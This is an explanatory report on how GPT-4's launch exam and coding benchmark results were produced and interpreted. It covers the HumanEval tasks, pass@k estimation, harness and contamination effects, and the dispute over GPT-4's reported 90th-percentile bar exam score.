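# GPT-4's exam and coding scores, and why success on simple code tasks did not carry over to realistic software engineering

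## What was claimed for GPT-4, and what a benchmark score is

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, which OpenAI launched on 14 March 2023. Two of the many test results published at the launch became the usual evidence of its abilities. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", and solved 67.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. OpenAI also described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same sentence as the bar exam result.

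The exam result drew far more attention than the caveat. Martinez (2024) judged it perhaps the most widely publicized capability in the launch material. OpenAI displayed it on several pages of its website, and media outlets and legal scholars repeated it. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, which OpenAI placed in the bottom 10%.

The programming results were more mixed than the HumanEval figure alone suggests. OpenAI also tested both models on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and on contests from Codeforces, a site that rates participants.

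| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 (0%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

Both Codeforces ratings fell below the 5th percentile. Depending on the row, GPT-4 looked like a fairly competent programmer or a very weak one.

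These are figures from 2023, and current models are far stronger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that the models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ordinary work is still a demanding test. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

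### From a prompt to a program

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a document, using internet text and licensed data, and then trained it further on human feedback. The user supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually at random but weighted by probability, and adds it to the text. The model and software repeat this process until a stopping rule ends the output.

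Because of the draw, the same prompt can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The procedure also does not run the program. A model can search files, execute code and try again only if someone builds software around it, called a scaffold, that lets it do so. Without a scaffold, the model produces its answer much as an exam candidate would write code on paper.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure this kind of writing. They built it for Codex, an earlier OpenAI model they had trained on public code. HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In each of its 164 tasks, the model receives an English description and the opening line of a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) in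 the programming language Python, and has to write the rest.

The functions are standalone, so each needs only its own inputs and the basic language. Most code in real projects has dependencies, which are things outside the code that it must use correctly, such as a stored value, another function or a library of ready-made code. HumanEval solutions are also short; *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts the average at 11.5 lines. Chen and colleagues themselves compared some of the tasks to simple software interview questions.

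### A sample task

The first task in the set is called `has_close_elements`. BigCode's *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack* reproduces it in full, with the solution and the tests. The model receives this opening line:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
```

The line specifies the function's name, its two inputs (a list of decimal numbers and a decimal threshold) and the type of its result, which must be true or false. According to the description, the function must check whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. In the first of two worked examples, the list is 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and the threshold is 0.5, so the answer is false because neighbouring numbers are 1.0 apart.

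The benchmark's software scores the answer by running unit tests, which are small programs that each run a piece of code and check the result against the expected one. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per task, and this task has seven. The third column below gives the smallest gap between any two numbers in the list, which shows why each expected result is right.

| List | Threshold | Smallest gap | Expected result |
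|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | True |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | False |
| 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | True |
| 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | False |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | True |
| 1.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | True |
| 1.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | False |

The reference solution is seven lines long. It compares every number with every other, computes the absolute difference, and returns true as soon as one difference falls below the threshold. BigCode also supplies a version with a deliberate bug, which leaves out the step that makes the difference positive. Subtracting 2.0 from 1.0 then gives −1.0, which is below every threshold, so the faulty function returns true for all seven lists. It passes four of the seven tests, but HumanEval gives no partial credit, so the answer counts as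 wrong.

That bug also shows why Chen and colleagues ran the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution. The faulty version is almost identical to the correct one, while a correct program could use a different method and share few words with the reference solution. When they applied BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, to Codex's programs, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

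The tasks are all small, but they differ widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues published three examples, each with the probability that a single attempt by their largest Codex model would pass. The probability was 0.9 for adding one to each number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

### What lies between the model and the score

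A harness is the set of prompts, sampling settings, tools and scoring code used to run a model on a benchmark. The harness for Codex cut off the output when the model started a new function or class, because it would otherwise have kept writing code. Some harness choices change the score by a large factor. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per task. When they drew 100 attempts and kept the one the model had given the highest average probability, the figure rose to 44.5%. When they counted a task as solved if any of the 100 attempts passed the tests, it reached 77.5%.

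Researchers therefore report such results as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a task passes all its tests. The 77.5% is a fair measure of what the model can sometimes produce, but it matches a user's experience only if the user already has tests to identify the correct solution.

The prompt is another part of the harness. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the question, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval with a zero-shot prompt, but OpenAI gave it five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

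A score can also be too high because of contamination, which means the model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand to avoid this. Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, where more than ten projects contained solutions to Codeforces problems. But even handwritten tasks can enter training data once they are published. HumanEval came out in July 2021, and GPT-4's training cutoff, the date its main training data ends, was September 2021. OpenAI said the training data also included a small amount of later material. These dates make contamination possible but do not show that it happened.

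### What the score is evidence of

If the harness is sound and the questions are new to the model, then GPT-4 did solve about two thirds of HumanEval. The claim that GPT-4 can program is broader and needs its own argument. That argument depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to language models, noting that researchers cannot measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, as they can height, and must infer it from test scores.

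*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent some phenomenon. In HumanEval, the task is to complete short functions, the metric is whether the tests pass, and the phenomenon is the ability to write code. Even when every question is good, the score can be a poor measure of the phenomenon. The paper's example is the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle larger numbers. Professional exams have the same problem, because their designers chose questions to distinguish between human candidates.

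One way to check validity is to compare several models' scores on several tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. A single score for a single model is not enough for this check.

Many benchmarks are published with little evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests why scores tend to overstate how much useful work a model can do. Benchmark designers often aim to show progress over past models, without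 reference to a human standard, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models towards the benchmark.

### Three senses of "carrying over"

Whether GPT-4's success on short tasks carried over to harder programming depends on what we compare: its score, the ranking of models, or the trend in scores over time.

A model that solves 67% of HumanEval will not necessarily solve 67% of a harder set. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4 solved 76% of easy LeetCode problems but 7% of hard ones. Du and colleagues found that all 11 models in their study did much worse on classes, which are groups of functions that share data, than on standalone functions. A lower score on harder tasks is expected, since people would also score lower. It becomes informative when researchers know what made the tasks harder and can tell whether the model lacked a skill, lacked information, or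 faced a stricter test.

Models can keep the same ranking on harder tasks even when their scores fall. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in every row of OpenAI's programming results, so HumanEval alone was enough to choose correctly between those two. The ranking is less reliable when more models are compared. Du and colleagues concluded that skill at writing single functions does not fully reflect skill at writing classes, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 led on both. In 2026, rankings still change with the subject tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared OpenAI's model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

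The trend concerns whether newer models that do better on the short tasks also improve on the harder work, and at what rate. OpenAI showed that progress on HumanEval could be predictable. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers forecast its pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six bands of difficulty. The forecasts were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest band. This is good evidence about the trend on HumanEval, but it doesn't show how fast models improve on other tasks. The gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 varied widely: 46 percentage points on easy LeetCode problems, 19 on HumanEval and 7 on hard LeetCode problems.

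Later researchers wanted one scale for both small and large tasks. The evaluation organisation METR uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

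Even on this scale, equal steps need not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

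## How the exam scores and percentiles were produced

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 30 exams and exam sections designed for people, from university admission tests to sommelier theory tests. Each score depends on the questions, the harness and the grader. Most results also come with a percentile, the share of human test-takers in a reference group who scored lower. The percentile therefore also depends on who is in that group.

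### The procedure for most exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official exams or on practice exams from study guides it had bought. Many are American admission tests: the SAT for college, the GRE for graduate school and the LSAT for law school. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams test school pupils on college-level material, and the AMC 10 and AMC 12 are school mathematics contests. OpenAI ran all of these itself, but collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford, ran the bar exam with their own test harness.

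For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI obtained two exams. It tested prompts and settings on one, then ran the other once for the reported score. Reporting the best of many attempts on the same exam would have inflated the score through luck. OpenAI had only one exam each for the USA Biolympiad, a school biology contest, and the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a set of study questions for doctors. It ran each of these once, using settings it had chosen by testing on the AP Biology exam.

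The multiple-choice prompts were few-shot. OpenAI's published example, for AP Art History, contains five solved questions, each with its options, a paragraph of explanation and the correct letter. The new question follows, and GPT-4 writes an explanation before giving a letter. This order can help because GPT-4 can base its answer on the explanation. OpenAI sampled the explanations at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 0 the most likely token is always chosen, and higher settings make unlikely tokens more probable.

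OpenAI found two mistakes after running the exams. A bug had limited the length of responses on both AMC tests, so the company fixed it and reran them. In some other runs, the code generated the answer letter in a separate step instead of reading it from the explanation. OpenAI believed that this made very little difference.

GPT-4 wrote each free-response answer only once, at a temperature of 0.6. OpenAI did not tune this method because grading by human experts is slow. On exams that reward good writing, such as AP English and the GRE essays, the prompt included one high-scoring sample essay to discourage very short answers. One or two outside contractors experienced in grading such essays marked each one. OpenAI marked the remaining answers itself, on their technical content, using official public rubrics. Because GPT-4 made only one attempt per question, the results don't show how much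 its marks would vary between attempts.

Some questions include pictures. In multiple-choice questions, the version of GPT-4 with vision received the image, while text-only models received only the word "IMAGE" and a meaningless file name. In written-answer questions, and throughout the Biolympiad, OpenAI's staff described every image in words, so a person had already interpreted the diagrams for the model.

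OpenAI converted correct answers into official scores by approximating each exam's own method. The simplest conversion, for the GRE, multiplies the share of correct answers by 40 and adds 130. GPT-4 got 33 of 40 quantitative questions right, which gives 0.825 × 40 + 130 = 163, the 80th percentile. The version without vision got 27 right, which gives 157, the 62nd percentile. AP exams are graded only from 1 to 5, so their percentiles are wide ranges. In AP Biology, 15% of candidates get a 5, so GPT-4's 5 puts it somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentile.

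OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from 1 March 2023 for multiple-choice questions, an unfinished version from 23 February for written answers, and a version from December 2022 for the Biolympiad. To check whether training on human feedback had changed the results, it also gave the multiple-choice sections to the model as it was before that training. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on the exams came mainly from its earlier training on text. Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and the AMC 12 rose from 20% to 32%. These are changes of four questions out of 30 and three out of 25, so the score on a single short exam is imprecise.

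### High and low results

The table gives half of the 30 results, in rough order of GPT-4's percentile.

| Exam | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Biolympiad semifinal 2020 | 87/150 | 99th–100th | 43/150 | 31st–33rd |
| GRE Verbal | 169/170 | ~99th | 154/170 | ~63rd |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710/800 | ~93rd | 670/800 | ~87th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 | ~90th | 213/400 | ~10th |
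| SAT Math | 700/800 | ~89th | 590/800 | ~70th |
| LSAT | 163 | ~88th | 149 | ~40th |
| AP Biology | 5/5 | 85th–100th | 4/5 | 62nd–85th |
| GRE Quantitative | 163/170 | ~80th | 147/170 | ~25th |
| AP Chemistry | 4/5 | 71st–88th | 2/5 | 22nd–46th |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 | ~54th | 4/6 | ~54th |
| AMC 12 | 60/150 | 45th–66th | 30/150 | 4th–8th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4/5 | 43rd–59th | 1/5 | 0th–7th |
| AP English Language | 2/5 | 14th–44th | 2/5 | 14th–44th |
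| AP English Literature | 2/5 | 8th–22nd | 2/5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 | 30/150 | 6th–12th | 36/150 | 10th–19th |

GPT-4 earned nine 5s, four 4s and two 2s across all 15 AP exams. OpenAI gave no percentiles for the medical questions or the three sommelier theory papers. GPT-4 got 75% of the medical questions right, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5, and scored between 77% and 92% on the sommelier papers.

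GPT-4 was weakest in competition mathematics and in writing. On the AMC 10, it got five of 25 questions right, about what random guessing among five options would produce, and did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. On both AP English exams and on GRE Writing, it did no better than GPT-3.5.

The writing results make the bar exam figure look odd, because half of the bar exam is writing. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives this as one reason for checking it. Another is that GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was larger on the bar exam than on any other test. By OpenAI's figures, it was 80 percentile points, compared with 48 on the LSAT, which also concerns law.

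### How the bar exam score adds up to 298

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, takes 12 hours over two days. Multiple-choice questions are worth half of its 400 points, and six essays and two practical tasks are worth the rest. In each practical task, candidates use a supplied file of facts and law to write a document such as a legal memo.

For its multiple-choice test, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) used a full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the real exam. The prompts were zero-shot, unlike those in OpenAI's own multiple-choice runs. Katz and colleagues tried two prompts at three temperatures, ran each combination three times, and averaged the 18 results. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average human candidate. It did best in contracts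 (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), which is also the hardest subject for people. People scored higher than GPT-4 in constitutional law and torts.

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 was about 17% behind human test-takers on bar exam questions. They predicted that a model could pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months, but it took only about three.

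The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. They also lightly reworded each essay sub-question into a complete sentence. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on marks out of six. Most states treat a four as a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks. Its essay marks included 5.0 in evidence and 3.5 in civil procedure. In its weakest answers, it failed to work out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult rule of property law.

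| Part | Format | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions, 6 hours | 75.7% correct | 158 of 200 |
| Essays | 6 essays, 3 hours | 4.2 of 6 | 84 of 120 |
| Practical tasks | 2 tasks, 3 hours | 4.2 of 6 | 56 of 80 |
| Total | 12 hours | | 298 of 400 |

To convert multiple-choice answers into points, Martínez multiplied the number of correct answers by 190/200 and looked up the result in a chart based on NCBE data. GPT-4 answered 75.7% correctly, or about 151 questions, which becomes about 144 and then a scaled score of 158. Katz and colleagues give 157 in their journal article, so their total is 297, one point below OpenAI's.

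The written points are a proportion of the maximum, so 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, becomes 140 out of 200. Real bar examiners instead scale the written marks to the multiple-choice scores, so that both halves have about the same average and spread. A human candidate with 4.2 out of 6 could therefore receive more or less than 140, depending on how well the other candidates wrote.

### The missing source for the 90th percentile

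OpenAI explained how it calculated percentiles for the SAT, GRE, AP and AMC exams and the Biolympiad, and cited score distributions for them. It cited nothing for the bar exam. It could not have used an official table, because the NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam. States usually publish only pass rates, since candidates only need to pass.

OpenAI's percentile claim most likely came from a footnote in an early draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues. Martínez found that the footnote mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" that would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile, but did not specify which chart. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, which fits OpenAI's claim well.

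February candidates are not representative, however. Most people take the bar exam in July, after law school, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters score much lower. The median Uniform Bar Exam score in Illinois was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

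A percentile is much easier to interpret when readers know who else took the exam. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested both models on a 2021 exam for surgeons training in plastic surgery, and used the exam's own table to convert marks into percentiles. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 97th percentile of 1,255 trainees, while GPT-3.5 was at the 3rd percentile.

### Estimating the percentile among first-time candidates

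Even the July chart includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally. Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time takers. No one publishes the distribution of their scores, so he assumed that it was normal (a bell curve). A normal distribution is defined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

The mean for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part is 143.8. Because examiners scale the written part to match, he assumed the same mean there, which makes 287.6 for the whole exam. For the standard deviation he used the pass rate and pass mark in New York, the state with the most candidates. If 25% of candidates fail, for example, then the pass mark must lie 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, since that is where a normal distribution puts the lowest quarter. In general,

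σ = (x − μ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations between them, negative if the pass mark is below the mean.

GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, and Martínez's method puts it at the 62nd percentile. In a normal distribution, the 62nd percentile is about 0.305 standard deviations above the mean, so the implied standard deviation is about 34 points (10.4 / 0.305).

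He then compared GPT-4 with people who had passed, by removing all scores below 270, the most common pass mark. He puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of this group in his paper's abstract and discussion, but at the 45th in the results section. The published journal version still contains both figures. The lower figure fits his method better. With a standard deviation of 34, about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore beats about 32 of every 70 people who pass, or 46%. A result of 48% would require a narrower spread of scores, which would also raise the estimate for all first-time candidates to about the 63rd percentile.

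| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois chart | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois chart | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

These estimates are rough. The estimate for the whole exam combines a national mean with one state's pass rate. The 15th percentile for writing is the least certain, because the exam has no separate pass mark for its written half. Martínez excluded everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270, but some of those people pass because they do well on the multiple-choice questions. Excluding them makes the comparison group better at writing than the people who actually pass, so the figure is probably a little low.

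No reasonable adjustment puts GPT-4 at the 90th percentile of first-time candidates, though. With a mean of 287.6, that would require a standard deviation of about 8 points, and more than 98% of first-time candidates would then score at least 270. But roughly one in five fails at the first attempt, according to Katz and colleagues.

With the same corrections, Martínez places GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, down from OpenAI's figure of the 10th. On his figures, GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is about 60 percentile points, smaller than OpenAI's 80 but still very large.

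### How reliable the score itself is

When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%. He followed the method of Katz and colleagues but added two temperatures and ran each combination of prompt and temperature five times, for 50 runs in total. Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two original prompts made a significant difference.

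A larger change to the prompt did affect the score. Martínez compared a prompt that only asked for an answer with one that also included solved bar exam questions and explanations. The solved examples raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.5%, which corresponds to a rise in scaled score from about 150 to 164, or from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates. The published score of 158 lies between these, so Katz and colleagues had not obtained the highest score the model could reach. They said that few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, would probably do better.

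The written score is less reliable. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed guide for each question, and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until they agree. They do not know who wrote each essay. Martínez objects that the graders of GPT-4's essays reported no such training and used no formal rubric. They compared its answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. The graders also knew at first which answers came from GPT-4.

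Katz and colleagues conceded that they could not reproduce the official process, but said that they had marked conservatively and that other lawyers who saw samples gave equal or higher marks. They also put all of GPT-4's answers online for readers to judge. Their journal article came out in April 2024, eleven months after Martínez first posted his critique. It lists his paper in its references, but the main text does not discuss his estimates or give a percentile for the whole exam. They do not seem to have published a separate reply.

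Much of this dispute concerns the percentile, because GPT-4 would still have passed even with a good deal of error in the marking. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273. To fall below 270, GPT-4 would have had to lose more than 28 points on the written parts, averaging less than 3.4 out of 6 instead of 4.2. Martínez agrees that only wildly inaccurate grading could change the result. The percentile for the written parts is far more sensitive to marking errors. He calculates that losing nine points would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale.

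Martínez told a lawyers' meeting that candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass, according to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024). He compared them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and do not train to run it faster. Someone who scores 280 may have been capable of 310. Even a correct percentile therefore compares GPT-4 with people who were not all trying for the highest score, which is another reason to prefer the pass to the percentile.

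### What a professional exam measures

Even a correct score and percentile would not show whether a model that passes the bar exam can do a lawyer's work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that exam results are very weak evidence of this. Professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so the bar exam exaggerates a model's abilities more than a person's.

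Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, put the argument in terms of construct validity. The bar exam should measure whether someone is ready to serve clients, but it samples only a small part of that work. Examiners assume that a person who can do the sampled part can also do much of the rest. Critics of the exam often dispute this assumption even for people, and it has less support for a language model. A model has read so many similar questions that it may reach the right answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs, and then fail when a new court decision changes the problem.

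Martínez adds that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book exam. The exam also covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, so even a perfect score doesn't fully measure the ability to handle a real case.

The practical tasks offer some evidence that GPT-4 did not rely on recall alone. They supply all the law the candidate needs, set in an imaginary state, and the instructions warn against relying on outside knowledge. Katz and colleagues expected these tasks to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because it would have to set aside what it had learned about real law. But GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both, and in the practical tasks it mostly avoided citing law from outside the file. There were only two such tasks, though, and the marks came from the same disputed grading.

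Exams have other merits as evidence. Their writers do not work for AI companies and have long experience of writing fair questions. Real candidates' scores provide a human comparison that most AI benchmarks lack. Examiners also write new questions every year, so researchers can test a model on material from after its training cutoff. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* did this with the written part of the German medical licensing exam. GPT-4 answered 85% of 937 questions from three exams correctly, while students averaged 76%. It scored 91% on the April 2022 exam, which was held seven months after its training cutoff and which students found no easier than the others. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have achieved that score by remembering published answers.

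When Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on questions from the American medical licensing exam in 2023, they took another precaution by using paywalled questions, which were less likely to be in the training data. *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics* reports that GPT-4 scored above the pass mark in their test. In an update to their article, Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed the use of paywalled questions and the researchers' acknowledgement that doing well on an exam is different from being useful in a clinic, but noted that the study did not test GPT-4 on real medical work.

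So there is good evidence that GPT-4 knew a lot of medicine and law and could apply it to short, self-contained problems. This helps somewhat in predicting professional ability, because doctors and lawyers need that knowledge to do their jobs. A low score would have been strong evidence that GPT-4 could not do these jobs, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could, because they also require skills that the exams barely test.

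Later studies of GPT-4.1, a successor that OpenAI released in 2025, show how much an exam's format matters. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports that a system built on GPT-4.1 passed the exam by checking its own answers. The study used the 2024 exam and the official points system, with a pass mark of 93 out of 175, and kept earlier years' questions for training. Because the pass mark is fixed, the result does not depend on which group of test-takers the system is compared with. However, each question has a definite correct answer, so the result does not measure legal writing.

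Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested both in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. They entered three models in the 2025 exam for adjudicators at Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The researchers did not know the questions in advance, worked under the candidates' time limits and submitted the models' answers without corrections. The official jury marked the written part. The models could search a library of statutes and past rulings, while human candidates relied on memory.

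GPT-4.1 did best, with 74% on the multiple-choice test. On the written part, where it had to decide a case and justify its decision, it got 37 points out of 100, below the pass mark of 50. The jury gave it no points for its use of legal provisions and found that it had invented a problem that was not in the case. Claude 4 Sonnet, from Anthropic, got 30 points, and Bielik, a small Polish model, got 8. This was only one written case in a specialised field, and the models are well behind those of late 2026. It is still a cleaner test of legal writing than GPT-4 had in 2023, because the questions were new and the regular examiners marked the answers.

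Karp and colleagues also gave another model, GPT-4o, the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark the same three judgments. It gave 88 points to GPT-4.1, 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik. The jury members themselves had found the judgments convincing at first glance, and saw the faults in the reasoning only when they read them closely.

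## How the coding scores were produced

OpenAI's launch report gives GPT-4 a score of 67.0% on HumanEval. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers published scores of 83%, 85% and 88% for GPT-4 on the same 164 tasks, using different model versions, prompts and ways of extracting the code from its replies. The highest of these scores fell to 76.2% under stronger tests.

### What HumanEval covers

Almost none of HumanEval's functions depend on other code. Du and colleagues found that 157 of the 164 functions (96%) are standalone and that the other seven use a library. *CoderEval* (2023) counts all 164 as standalone, probably because it treats Python's standard library as part of the language.

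*DevEval* (2024) reports that 73.8% of the functions in 500 software projects have dependencies. HumanEval tests models on functions without dependencies, which make up only about a quarter of the functions in those projects.

Chen and colleagues ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops a faulty or malicious program from damaging the computer or reaching the network. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted a median of seven tests per task, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 105. Du and colleagues found that the tests run 98.8% of the statements in the reference solutions but only 83.2% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at a condition. About one branch in six goes untested, so a model can get those cases wrong and still pass.

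### Estimating pass@k

One attempt per task gives a noisy score because a model's output varies. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 solutions per task and used them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Suppose that one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the quantity that pass@k estimates. Nobody knows the true p, so researchers draw n solutions, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass all the tests. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k solutions contain no correct one, and subtract that share from 1:

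pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(n, k) possible groups, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

For example, suppose a model writes five solutions to a task and two are correct. Three of the five fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. There are ten ways to choose three of the five solutions, and only one of them includes no correct solution, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

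A simpler method is to put the observed success rate of 0.4 into the first formula, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)^3 = 0.784. Chen and colleagues show that this method underestimates the result on average, because it amounts to drawing three solutions with replacement, so the same failed solution can count two or three times.

The formula based on groups has no such bias. Before sampling, each group of k solutions has a probability of (1 − p)^k of failing entirely. The share of failing groups therefore also averages (1 − p)^k over many repetitions, which is what the estimate should subtract from 1.

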